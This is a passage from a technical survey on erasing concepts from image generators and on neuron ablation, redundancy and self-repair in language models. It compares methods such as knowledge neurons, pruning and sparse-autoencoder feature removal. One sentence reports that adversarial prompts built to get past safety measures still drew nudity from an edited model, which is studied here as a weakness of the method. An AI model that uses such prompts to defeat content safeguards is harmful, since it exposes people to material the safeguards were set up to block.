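The first term on the right is how likely the model is to produce the picture without a prompt, and the second is how well the picture fits the word. In classifier-free guidance, the prediction for empty text corresponds to the first term, and the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt corresponds to the second. Suppose 3 in 100 pictures generated from empty text contain a dog. A method that only interferes with guidance stops the prompt "dog" from working but leaves this figure at about 3 in 100, while a method that destroys the concept brings it close to zero.

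The study used four categories of probes on erased models and found signs of both mechanisms, which it calls guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. The distinction explains previously puzzling differences between erasure methods, since two models can both fail to draw a dog on request yet retain different amounts of the concept. It also bears on the trade-off between removing a concept thoroughly and preserving everything else.

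Most of the localisation experiments concern guidance. Giving a few layers a neutral prompt changes their text input without changing any weights, so it identifies the layers through which the word "dog" affects the image. Editing the text encoder also changes the word's influence, but at an earlier stage. The pruning method of Nguyen and colleagues targets guidance too, but it sets weights to zero for every prompt, including an empty one, so it may also lower the likelihood of the concept.

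Zeroing the 14 dog neurons did not stop the prompt from producing dogs, which was the easier of the two tasks. The Van Gogh neurons lie in cross-attention, where the prompt enters the network, so zeroing them may have stopped his name from producing his style while leaving intact the weights elsewhere that produce his brushwork.

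## Redundancy and recovery after ablation in language models

Spread and redundancy could both explain why the network still generated dogs after losing 14 neurons. Here, a backup is a part of the network that was already supplying the same information. A third possibility is compensation, in which later layers change their output in response to the loss. These explanations are easier to separate in language models than in image generators, because researchers can measure the probability of the word a model gives as its answer, and can test thousands of facts instead of judging a few pictures.

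In principle, one could tell the three apart by running each ablation twice, once letting the later layers respond freely and once holding their outputs at the values they had in the intact network.

| Why the concept survived | Later layers held | Later layers free | Zeroing more neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Slightly weaker | Slightly weaker | Gradual decline |
| Backup | Still there | Still there | Little change until the backup goes, then a sudden loss |
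| Compensation | Much weaker | Mostly restored | Less recovery once the compensating layer goes too |

### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character. The network had a single layer of 4,096 units, whose values it updated after every byte. The training data did not mark reviews as positive or negative, yet one unit came to track sentiment closely. A simple threshold on that unit classified 92.30 percent of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. They concluded that this one unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment.

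Holding the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews usually gave them the matching tone, but one review written with the negative setting begins "Great little item."

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, asked what remained without the unit. They trained classifiers on the network's final state, with and without it, and measured their accuracy on four collections of reviews:

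| Units given to the classifier | Stanford film reviews | Rotten Tomatoes | Product reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

A classifier that used the sentiment neuron alone performed nearly as well as one that used all the units, but removing that neuron from the full set made little difference. Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 100 units at random, a thousand times, and trained a classifier on each draw. Most of these classifiers beat the one that used only the sentiment neuron, which shows that many units carried information about sentiment.

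However, the sentiment neuron was working while the network read each review. The researchers deleted its value only afterward, from the list they gave to the classifier. The other units could have received their information about sentiment from that neuron a few words earlier. The classifier could also learn new weights for the remaining values, which the rest of a generator cannot do when someone zeroes a neuron. The result shows that the information was redundant at the end of a review, but not that the network could still have written a convincing complaint without the neuron. Holding the neuron at zero while the network reads and writes would test whether it could.

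*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) cites this result and describes a more general limit of ablation. Zeroing a unit shows how a trained network behaves without a unit it had learned to rely on, but not whether having such a unit benefits a network, because a network trained without it might have done equally well.

*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of sentiment in a range of models. A direction can involve many neurons, so sentiment can still be spread across them. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing such a direction from three language models made them worse at classifying sentiment, while removing random directions did not.

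### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT, a model that fills in blanks such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They searched the hidden neurons of its feed-forward layers, 3,072 in each of 12 layers. If P(w) is the probability of the right answer when a neuron has activation w, and w̄ is its normal activation, the neuron's score is

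Attr = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where P′ is the gradient of P and the integral follows the neuron from zero up to its normal value. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is the probability lost by zeroing that neuron alone. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps. The score therefore fits a zeroing test much better than the gradient ranking in the dog experiment. Like that ranking, though, it misses redundancy, because two neurons that could each supply "Dublin" alone would both score zero.

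*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* kept neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one and recurred across differently worded prompts for the same fact. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average. That average is weak evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts, because the researchers adjusted how often a neuron had to recur, separately for each relation, until the average lay between two and five.

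Zeroing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 percent. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen by activation lowered it by only 1.47 percent. A fall of 29 percent would take an answer from a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which may still leave it ahead of every other word. The four neurons therefore mattered for a fact, but most of the support for it came from other parts of the model.

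*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) also found that the effect of zeroing neurons depends on how they are chosen. It compared eight methods of choosing ten feed-forward neurons to zero in GPT-2 and Llama. Choosing them by activation size alone worked poorly, possibly because some very active neurons promote competing words.

Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the outgoing weights of the 20 neurons that appeared most often across a relation's facts. They then measured the model's perplexity, where higher is worse.

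| Relation erased | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1450 | 2996 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2279 | 5202 | +4.3% |
| Place of work | 58.0 | 140 | +10.1% |

The ablation mainly damaged its target, citizenship, but did not fully erase it. BERT still predicted citizenship far better than it had predicted places of birth before the ablation.

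*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) calls it ambitious to claim that knowledge neurons store knowledge. It cites Geva and colleagues' earlier finding that feed-forward neurons respond to shallow patterns in text, such as periods of time ending in the letter "a". In an example from Dai and colleagues, the neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 for a sentence that calls Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland, but only 1.27 for one that calls it an iconic destination. The difference could come from stored knowledge of the fact or from the word "capital".

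Another objection is that the layers where tracing locates a fact do not predict the layers where editing it works, as Hase and colleagues reported in 2023. This may be because information about the fact passes through many layers, so an edit can redirect it in a layer that does not store it. The same gap between locating and editing appeared in Stable Diffusion, where recalculating cross-attention weights removed objects cleanly but zeroing such weights did not.

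### Zeroing thousands of neurons for one relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, zeroed far larger sets of neurons and compared them with random sets. They studied 12 relations, such as a company and its chief executive, in the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of Llama-2. They defined a neuron as one output of a feed-forward matrix, and the smaller model has 835,584 of them. They ranked the neurons by how well their activation separated prompts about one relation from prompts about others, and took the top 3,000, or 0.36 percent. They then tested each relation on 50 facts about people, companies or places they had not used to find the neurons.

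Zeroing 3,000 random neurons hardly changed accuracy, on average over ten draws, whereas zeroing the selected neurons clearly lowered it for most relations. General damage therefore cannot be the main cause of the drop. Accuracy reached zero in only one case, the countries of landmarks in the larger model. In the other cases the model still recalled some facts, so the 3,000 selected neurons did not hold everything it needed for the relation.

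Liu and colleagues also varied the number of zeroed neurons in the smaller model from 10 to 50,000. Zeroing 3,000 or 10,000 substantially reduced accuracy for most relations. But zeroing just 50 cut accuracy on stars' constellations from 80 to 50 percent, while accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20 percent after zeroing 50,000. They suspect that a relation with fewer possible answers depends on fewer neurons. If they are right, breadth partly explains the difference between concepts, as it might for "dog" and "English springer".

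The sets also overlapped. Those for people's mothers and fathers shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and zeroing the father set lowered accuracy on mothers. In both models, zeroing the neurons for a person's sport damaged answers about playing positions, but zeroing the position neurons did not damage answers about sports, possibly because the model has to identify the sport before it can name the position. Some effects were harder to predict. Zeroing the constellation neurons damaged answers about which continent a landmark is on, and in the smaller model, zeroing the neurons for any of five other relations improved answers about mothers. Average accuracy on other relations stayed stable when up to about 3,000 neurons were zeroed. At 50,000, zeroing the set for company headquarters brought accuracy on every relation close to zero, so that set probably included neurons the model needs to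 answer any question.

Liu and colleagues ran the same search for 11 concepts, such as "company" and "city", and compared the results with the relation sets in the larger model. The neurons for "company" overlapped noticeably with those for chief executives, but the neurons for "person" overlapped little with those for mothers. Liu and colleagues suggest that "person" is too general to have closely associated neurons. "Dog" is also general, though much less so. Overlap alone does not show how hard it would be to remove either concept.

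### How far a gradual decline points to spread

According to the formula for what remains after zeroing, a feature spread evenly over many neurons should fade gradually as more of them are zeroed, while a feature held in a small set of neurons should drop steeply and then level off. The slow decline in Llama-2 therefore suggests that the model spreads a relation over thousands of neurons.

However, the curves show averages over 50 facts. If each fact depended on a different neuron, and these 50 neurons were scattered through the ranking, zeroing neurons in ranked order would remove the facts abruptly, one after another, but the average would fall just as smoothly. The relation would be spread over 50 neurons even though each fact depended on only one.

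Liu and colleagues found 103 facts that the model still got right without the top 1,000 neurons but got wrong without the top 3,000. They then zeroed only the 2,000 neurons that were in the larger group but not the smaller one. If each fact depended on one neuron among those 2,000, the model should have got all 103 wrong, but it got only 25 wrong. It got the other 78 right without either the top 1,000 or the next 2,000, but not without both.

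That result is evidence against the search having ranked the essential neurons too low, at least for those 78 facts. It does not show whether each group holds part of a signal that has to stay above some threshold or whether each can supply the answer alone. Measuring the probability of the right answer would help to distinguish these explanations, since it should fall somewhat after the loss of either group if the signal is spread across both, and hardly at all if one group backs up the other.

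How often a fact appears in the training data may also affect whether it survives zeroing. Llama-2's training data is not public, so Liu and colleagues counted how often each fact's subject and object appeared together in documents from Dolma, a large open collection of text. For most relations, the facts that survived were more common than those that did not. The difference was statistically significant in the larger model (p = 0.03) but not in the smaller one (p = 0.11).

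A concept can also decline sharply and then level off. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) zeroed the neurons in each layer that ranked highest for an emotion. The emotion's score dropped sharply with two and four neurons per layer, then barely changed up to 128. But the score measured how far the model's activations pointed in the emotion's direction, not what the model wrote. The researchers also zeroed the neurons only at the last word of the prompt, so the remaining score could have come from attention heads or from information about earlier words.

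### Compensation within a single pass

The ablations above leave open whether the rest of the network reacts. *The Hydra Effect* measured this in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts, for example one that asks for the sport a baseball player professionally plays. In such a model every layer adds its output to a running total, and a final matrix turns the total into a score, called a logit, for each possible next word. The study compared two quantities:

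- The direct effect of a layer is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer.
- The total effect is the change in that logit when the experimenter replaces the layer's output and lets all later layers respond.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because losing a layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. Replacing the output of attention layer 18 with its output for unrelated prompts made attention layer 20 contribute more to the right answer than it had in the intact model. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

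In a second kind of recovery, some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the logit of the preferred answer lowered it less when an attention layer supporting that answer was missing. Suppose the missing layer had contributed 10 to the logit. If another attention layer now adds 4 more, and the feed-forward layers subtract 3 less, the logit falls by only 3. The two responses together restored about 70 percent of the loss at the middle layers, where the recovery was strongest. They did not restore all of it at any layer past the thirteenth.

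These figures come from replacing the outputs of whole layers with outputs from other prompts, so they don't show how much a network recovers after losing a handful of neurons. The study also left open whether the later layer rebuilds the missing information or just makes the same word more likely. This model's training had never randomly switched off parts of the network, so the study rejected such training as the reason networks learn to repair themselves.

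The effect has been reported in more than one model. *The Hydra Effect* cites the backup attention heads that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 in 2022. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists further observations of self-repair from 2024, by Lad and colleagues and by Rushing and Nanda.

In their own study, the researchers examined intact networks. In five of seven families of language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The contributions of neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models.

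This suggests how part of the recovery could happen without any backup, though it is not a replication of the Hydra effect. If a layer adds 10 to a feature and the next layer normally subtracts 2, the network ends up with 8. Without the first layer, the next layer has nothing to correct, so the loss is 8 instead of 10. An experimenter who knew only the first layer's contribution would expect a loss of 10 and think that something had made up for a fifth of it.

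### Relearning through further training

A network's weights stay fixed during a single pass, but training it again changes them and can restore a removed concept. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They trained three small language models to label names in text, ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names, and set the weights of the top half to zero. Then they repeated the training. The table gives F1, a measure of labelling accuracy from 0 to 1, across all kinds of names.

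| Model and neurons removed | Before | After pruning | After 2 rounds of training | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

After its concept neurons were pruned, DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability, then regained most of it after two passes through the training data. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did more harm than pruning the supposed concept neurons, which weakens the case that those neurons held the concept. Lo and colleagues reason that random neurons probably carry no coherent concept, but that does not explain why removing them did more harm. The ranking used to select concept neurons seems to have missed much of what the task depended on in this model.

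The relearned concept was distributed differently across the layers. Before pruning, the last layer of DistilBERT had the largest share of neurons that stood out for place names, 22 percent. After retraining, its share was 9 percent, and the layer two before it had the largest share, 20 percent. Neurons that took up the concept had often responded to similar concepts before. One neuron originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two rounds of retraining, its list included "Palestinian" and "Damascus". After eight, the list consisted of "Maltese", "Malaysian" and "Nordic", along with "Bronze" and "Egyptian" from the original list.

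Relearning may thus create shared neurons, which would make it harder to remove the concept again without collateral damage. But relearning is weak evidence that the remaining half of the neurons already held a backup of the concept. The training data labelled place names explicitly, so the models were taught the concept again, and their recovery shows only that those neurons could learn it. Relearning also differs from the change in TRuST, where the set of salient neurons shifted while training was removing a concept.

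### What should carry over to image generators

The lessons about method should carry over directly. Scoring neurons by the estimated effect of zeroing them identified much more influential neurons than scoring them by activation alone. Low collateral damage does not by itself show that a set of neurons is specific to a concept. In an image-captioning model, *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) found that the neurons chosen by one rival method affected other knowledge least, but also suppressed the target less.

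Both language and image networks probably also spread concepts over many neurons, since the argument doesn't depend on the output being text. If more frequent concepts are also more robust in image networks, setting the same number of weights to zero should affect dogs less than rarely photographed animals. One could test this by pruning weights for common and rare breeds in the same layers.

The 70 percent figure should not be carried over to Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion also has connections that carry earlier outputs past a layer and add them to its result, so later layers could respond to a missing contribution, but these connections alone do not determine how strongly they respond. The network also runs 40 or 50 times to make one picture. If it compensated even a little at each step, it would start the next step from a picture that already looked slightly more like a dog. A single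 pass through a language model cannot show this kind of recovery.

The pruning studies on Stable Diffusion scored the finished pictures, and these scores can't distinguish a backup from compensation. *The Hydra Effect* notes that its framework could include diffusion models if one treats the random noise as an additional input. One could zero the 14 dog neurons within one denoising step and compare the results when later layers are free to respond and when they are held fixed, starting from the same noisy picture each time. The difference between the predictions for "dog" and for empty text could replace the logit. If this difference shrinks sharply only when the later layers are held fixed, those layers compensate for the missing neurons when free to respond.

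Training the pruned model on pictures without any animals would test relearning better than training it on photographs of dogs, which could teach the concept from scratch. If the model could draw dogs again after the animal-free training, it must have kept much of what it needed to draw them.

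## Removing learned features or directions instead of neurons

If concepts share neurons, removing something finer than a neuron should do less damage to other concepts. Several research groups have tried this with the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in a layer's activations. In the best cases, a single direction is enough to suppress a style or nudity almost completely. Objects have been harder to suppress, and most of the methods do more than switch a feature off.

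### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of cross-attention blocks in Stable Diffusion 1.5. At every denoising step, such a block puts out a 16 × 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position. Each position supplies one training example x, and the autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc · (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

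The encoder turns the 1,280 numbers into 20,480, and TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from those 32. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is that feature's strength. Training adjusts both matrices to lower

‖x − x̂‖² + α · L_aux

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second trains features that have stopped activating to help with the reconstruction, so that they don't go unused. Because the autoencoder can use so few features for each position, it does best when they match patterns that recur in the activations, such as a brick texture or the ears of a rabbit. The training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

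The reconstruction missed about 18 percent of the variation in the block that Cywiński and Deja used for objects and 20 percent in the block they used for styles. They add the missing part back unchanged after every edit. This protects the picture, but it also preserves any information about the target in that part.

### Subtracting a feature

Subtracting feature i's contribution, z_i times its direction, from the activation removes the feature. The pentagon of five features in two neurons shows why this can be cleaner than zeroing a neuron. If features B and C are both present at strength 1, the two neurons have activations of −0.50 and 1.54.

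| Intervention | Readout of B | Readout of C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Zero neuron 1 | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| Subtract C's contribution | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Delete everything along C's direction | 0.90 | 0 |

Subtracting C's contribution gives readouts of 1 and 0.31, exactly what they would be if C had never been there. Zeroing the neuron leaves most of C in place and distorts B. Deleting everything along C's direction removes C completely but also removes a tenth of B, because the two directions overlap. The subtraction is exact only if the autoencoder estimates C's strength correctly, and a trained autoencoder estimates it only approximately.

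### Separate scores for styles and objects

Cywiński and Deja chose features by comparing prompts with and without the concept. A feature's score is its share of the total activation on prompts with the concept, minus its share on the other prompts. They computed the scores separately for each denoising step, so the chosen features can differ between steps.

They did not set the chosen features to zero. Where a feature's strength z exceeded its average, they replaced it with

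γ · μ · z

where μ is the feature's mean strength on prompts with the concept and γ is a negative number. If z is 2 and μ is 0.5, then γ = −1 gives −1, and γ = −30 gives −30. The edit therefore adds the opposite of the feature to the activation, which is a much stronger intervention than ablation.

They tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, the benchmark that scores the removal of styles and objects in the same way:

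| Measure | Removing a style | Removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures without the target | 96.8% | 84.2% |
| Other concepts of the same kind still recognised | 98.7% | 90.1% |
| Concepts of the other kind still recognised | 98.1% | 76.8% |

For styles, one feature per step and γ = −1 worked well throughout. Objects needed separate tuning, with an average of 1.9 features and values of γ from −1 to −30. Dogs and cats each used one feature per step, with γ = −15 for dogs and γ = −30 for cats.

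Objects were harder to remove than styles even when features were removed instead of neurons. Seven of the nine other methods compared also removed objects less often than styles, so the difficulty is not limited to autoencoders. However, the benchmark's recently learned styles may be unusually easy to remove.

The choice of block could also explain part of the gap. To find the best place for each autoencoder, Cywiński and Deja bypassed the cross-attention blocks one at a time. Bypassing the style block removed the style almost entirely. Bypassing the object block damaged objects more than bypassing any other block did, but the objects remained visible, so other parts of the network can produce a recognisable object without it. This would explain why some objects needed such large negative values, since the edit has to counteract those other parts.

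Some evidence also suggests that information about objects is spread across features. Cywiński and Deja trained a simple classifier to recognise the object from a handful of features. It did best with the features they had selected, but with the same number of random features it still did much better than guessing. Random features would be of little use if only one or two of the 20,480 carried information about the object.

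The features depend on the autoencoder's training data as well as on the generator. When Cywiński and Deja trained an autoencoder on only 25 of the 50 styles, the method removed those styles in 99.8 percent of pictures but the other 25 in only 51 percent, even though the generator was the same. Finding a single feature for a style therefore shows that the autoencoder has learned to isolate the style, but not that the generator has one unit for it.

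### The "single neuron" that erases nudity

He, Weng and colleagues (2025) claimed in *A Single Neuron Works* that manipulating one neuron is enough to erase a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their "neuron" is a feature of a sparse autoencoder trained on the text encoder, which processes the prompt before the image-generating network uses it. The autoencoder has 3,072 features, four times the 768 numbers that represent each word. Changing one feature can alter all 768 numbers, so the result doesn't show that a single unit of the original model holds the concept.

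To find the feature for nudity, He et al. used 100 pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". They kept only features that were active for the first kind of prompt and never for the second, then ranked them by how often and how strongly they were active. They subtracted the top feature's direction from the text representation, scaled by a coefficient λ.

| Features manipulated | Detections of nudity | Similarity to ordinary captions |
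|---|---|---|
| None | 646 | 31.34 |
| 1 | 25 | 30.97 |
| 10 | 23 | 30.89 |
| 20 | 17 | 30.87 |

Removing the top feature alone eliminated 96 percent of the detections, and removing nineteen more eliminated few of the rest. Removal was already strong with λ at 0.8, and the feature did not have to be pushed far past zero as it was in *SAeUron*. Nudity therefore comes close to having a single direction in this text encoder. But He and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on 30,000 prompts, many of them selected for explicit or other inappropriate content, which made it likely to learn a feature for nudity.

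Violence was harder to remove. The share of violent pictures fell from 40.1 to 17.7 percent, and two methods that change the model's weights did slightly better. Violence covers many kinds of scene, but He and colleagues used only the words "violence, blood, bleeding" for it. They also removed guns and knives, but showed this only in example pictures, so there is no count to compare with the number of surviving dogs.

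Editing the feature is a good way to block ordinary requests for nudity, but it changes only the text representation. The U-Net can still draw nudity if a prompt elicits it without relying on that feature. On a set of adversarial prompts that researchers designed to get past safety measures, the edited model still produced nudity 42.6 percent of the time, compared with 98.7 percent for the original.

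### Protecting features that overlap with the target

Subtracting a direction can still harm concepts whose directions overlap with it. *OrthoEraser* first looks for the concepts at risk. It zeroes the target features, rebuilds the activation, and passes it through the encoder again. The features whose strengths change most are the coupled features. No later layer runs during this test, so it finds features that overlap within one layer's activations but would miss a concept that depends on the target only in later layers.

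The researchers then remove from the target direction everything that lies along the coupled features, and subtract only the rest. If P projects onto the space spanned by the coupled features, the edit is

h̃ = h − λ · (I − P) · d

where h is the activation and d is the combined contribution of the target features. The coupled features' readouts stay exactly as they were, but some of the target may survive. If a share s² of the target direction's squared length lies in the protected space, the fraction of the target left is

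1 − λ(1 − s²)

In the pentagon, removing C while protecting B leaves 10 percent of C at λ = 1. If s² were 0.64, the edit would leave 64 percent of the target, and removing all of it would take a λ of 2.8, with larger side effects on anything the method doesn't protect. Orthogonal projection therefore involves a tradeoff between removing one concept and preserving another, and the tradeoff gets worse the more the two overlap.

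The method did very well on nudity, reducing the count to 5, while He and colleagues had reduced it to 17. Similarity to ordinary captions stayed at 31.33. FID, which here measures how much the pictures for ordinary captions differ from the original model's, was 1.15, compared with 16.64 for the earlier method.

The better removal may come partly or entirely from the choice of layer rather than from the projection. *OrthoEraser* edits layer 10 of the text encoder, while He and colleagues edited layer 9. When its method is applied at layer 9, *OrthoEraser* reports 17 detections, the same as the earlier method with 20 features.

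The better picture quality may have a second cause. According to their formula, He and colleagues subtract an amount that depends on a fixed list of words for nudity, whatever the prompt. *OrthoEraser* subtracts the target features only as strongly as the prompt activates them. For a caption about a bus, it would subtract almost nothing, so the picture would hardly change even without the projection. Running *OrthoEraser* with P set to zero would show how much protecting the coupled features adds.

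### Two features for nudity and nine for a parachute

Nudity and styles may be easier to remove than other concepts. *Concept Acupuncturist* searched publicly available autoencoders for SDXL-Turbo, a generator that needs only one to four denoising steps. Nobody had trained these autoencoders with a particular erasure target in mind, so they give a fairer picture of how concepts are divided among features. Suppressing one feature removed nudity, but suppressing each of the five most active features for churches in turn did not remove churches.

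Their method selects every feature that scores at least a fifth as high as the best one:

| Model | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | 2 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| SDXL | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The researchers suggest that a church needs more features because it consists of several visual parts, such as spires and walls. This fits the suspicion that "dog" is a set of features for fur, snouts and ears.

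The counts are only a rough guide to how spread out a concept is. A different threshold would give different counts. The gap between Van Gogh and churches is also much smaller in SDXL than in SDXL-Turbo, although both searches used the same autoencoders. Four concepts are too few for a general claim about styles and objects.

*Concept Acupuncturist* uses an autoencoder to compute what a cross-attention block would output with the target's features reversed. It then fine-tunes the block to produce that output itself, so the autoencoder doesn't have to stay attached to the generator. The paper compares this method with *ConceptPrune*'s neuron pruning and with *SAeUron*. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier no longer found the target, and the average FID for other prompts.

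| Model and method | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, *ConceptPrune* | 71.2 | 66.1 | 21.6 | 21.2 | 37.4 |
| SDXL-Turbo, *SAeUron* | 24.8 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 27.8 |
| SDXL-Turbo, *Concept Acupuncturist* | 97.6 | 62.5 | 70.4 | 46.0 | 30.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, *ConceptPrune* | 69.6 | 81.6 | 28.0 | 26.0 | 81.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, *SAeUron* | 100 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 92.0 | 266.8 |
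| Stable Diffusion 1.4, *Concept Acupuncturist* | 96.0 | 91.6 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 82.3 |

The feature-based edit was clearly better than neuron pruning at removing objects, and it did similar or less damage to other pictures. Pruning was slightly better at removing Van Gogh's style from SDXL-Turbo. The SDXL-Turbo figures are for four denoising steps.

The comparison, however, has serious weaknesses as a test of features against neurons. In its original study, *ConceptPrune* left its target recognisable in only 1.7 percent of pictures, averaged over ten objects including churches and parachutes. In this rerun, the pruned Stable Diffusion 1.4 still produced churches in 72 percent. The two studies used different versions of the model and different classifiers, but a gap this large suggests that the rerun used poor settings. The *SAeUron* rerun also looks doubtful, because its FID of 266.8 means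 that it severely damaged the other pictures.

*Concept Acupuncturist* also changes far more of the network than pruning does. It fine-tunes a block with 13.6 percent of the U-Net's parameters, while pruning zeroed 0.25 percent. Some of its advantage may come from being free to set many weights to new values. To isolate the effect of using features, one could fine-tune the same block towards outputs computed with selected neurons zeroed.

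Pruning's one advantage was that it made nudity harder to bring back. On three sets of prompts that test for this, the pruned model produced nudity 2.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 8.6 percent for *Concept Acupuncturist*. The researchers attribute the difference to pruning zeroing the neurons directly. Doing so may damage more of the network but leave fewer ways to recover the concept.

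*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) applies transcoders, which are close relatives of sparse autoencoders, to newer generators. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, also using only a few active features. Its features therefore describe steps in the layer's computation. For example, one feature might detect the word "dog" in the input and add fur to the output, and removing that feature would remove that step.

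### Feature splitting and a supervised remedy

The main difficulty for all these methods is feature splitting, in which an autoencoder divides one concept among several features. The limit on active features encourages this. Describing a spaniel with a general dog feature and a breed feature uses two of the 32 allowed active features, while a dedicated spaniel feature uses only one. An autoencoder with room for thousands of features may therefore learn features for many kinds of dog but none for dogs in general. Removing the strongest "dog" feature would then remove only one kind of dog. Because splitting is partly a product of the autoencoder, the number of features for a concept does not directly measure how widely the generator spreads that concept.

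Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *SAEmnesia*, countered this by telling the autoencoder which concepts to keep together. They started from an ordinary trained autoencoder, assigned each of 20 objects and 50 styles to its highest-scoring feature, and continued training with an extra loss,

−log σ(v_c)

where v_c is the assigned feature's value before TopK and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is high if the concept is in the prompt but its feature is weak. Another term discourages object features and style features from rising and falling together, and a third keeps activations small.

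For flowers, the best feature's score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404 and stood well clear of the rest. Removing an object then required only one feature, with an average multiplier of −6.6 where the unsupervised autoencoder had needed −21.3. Cassano and colleagues reran *SAeUron* for comparison:

| Removing an object | *SAeUron* | *SAEmnesia* |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures without the target | 87.2% | 94.7% |
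| Other objects still recognised | 85.6% | 91.4% |
| Styles still recognised | 74.1% | 88.5% |

Supervision improved both removal and preservation. The generator's weights were the same for the two methods, so splitting in the autoencoder must have caused some of the earlier trouble with objects. The improvement also means that a single direction in one block can control an object fairly well, even if the object involves many of the block's neurons. But the multipliers are still well below zero, so the result doesn't show that switching the feature off would be enough.

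SalUn, which fine-tunes about half of the model's weights, still had a higher average on objects, 94.3 percent against 91.5. When Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects together, the targets were absent from 92.4 percent of pictures, but the model's accuracy on everything else fell to 60.9 percent.

Cats and dogs remained partly entangled. They had the same top feature at ten denoising steps in both *SAeUron* and the main version of *SAEmnesia*. Training that version from scratch reduced the number to three and lowered the average score by less than one point. Three other versions had no shared steps, but one removed objects in only 66.9 percent of pictures, and the other two preserved styles in only 57.7 and 42.5 percent. The term that separates features only separates those for objects from those for styles, so nothing in the main version's training specifically separates cats from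 dogs.

Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that giving every concept its own feature may become difficult with a vocabulary of 20,000 or more. For a concept outside the original 70, one can either retrain the autoencoder or use the existing feature that scores highest, which brings back the risk of splitting. A preliminary test on SDXL-Turbo was also less encouraging. Compared with an unsupervised autoencoder, the method raised object removal from 13.9 to 63.6 percent but lowered recognition of other objects from 85.6 to 45.2 percent. These figures are unreliable because the classifiers were trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images.

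### Changing directions and reserving dimensions

An edit can also change directions without an autoencoder. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* treats each column of a weight matrix as a neuron. In its toy experiment, changing the neurons' magnitudes affected "cat" far less than rotating their directions did. Shortening a column weakens its signal but leaves the signal's direction unchanged, so later layers can still use it. If every column that contributes to "cat" shrinks by half, half of the readout remains, and later layers may restore the rest. Rotating the combined signal by 90 degrees reduces the old readout to zero without changing the signal's strength.

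Zeroing is the extreme case of changing a magnitude. Zeroing every column that carries "cat" would remove the signal. Zeroing only a few weakens the combined signal but often leaves its direction nearly unchanged, which would explain why the network still generates dogs after losing 14 neurons. Rotating the signal by 60 degrees halves the readout, just as halving its magnitude does, so the comparison between the two kinds of change depends on their sizes. A rotation may also send the signal into directions that belong to other concepts, so the picture may show something else in place of the cat.

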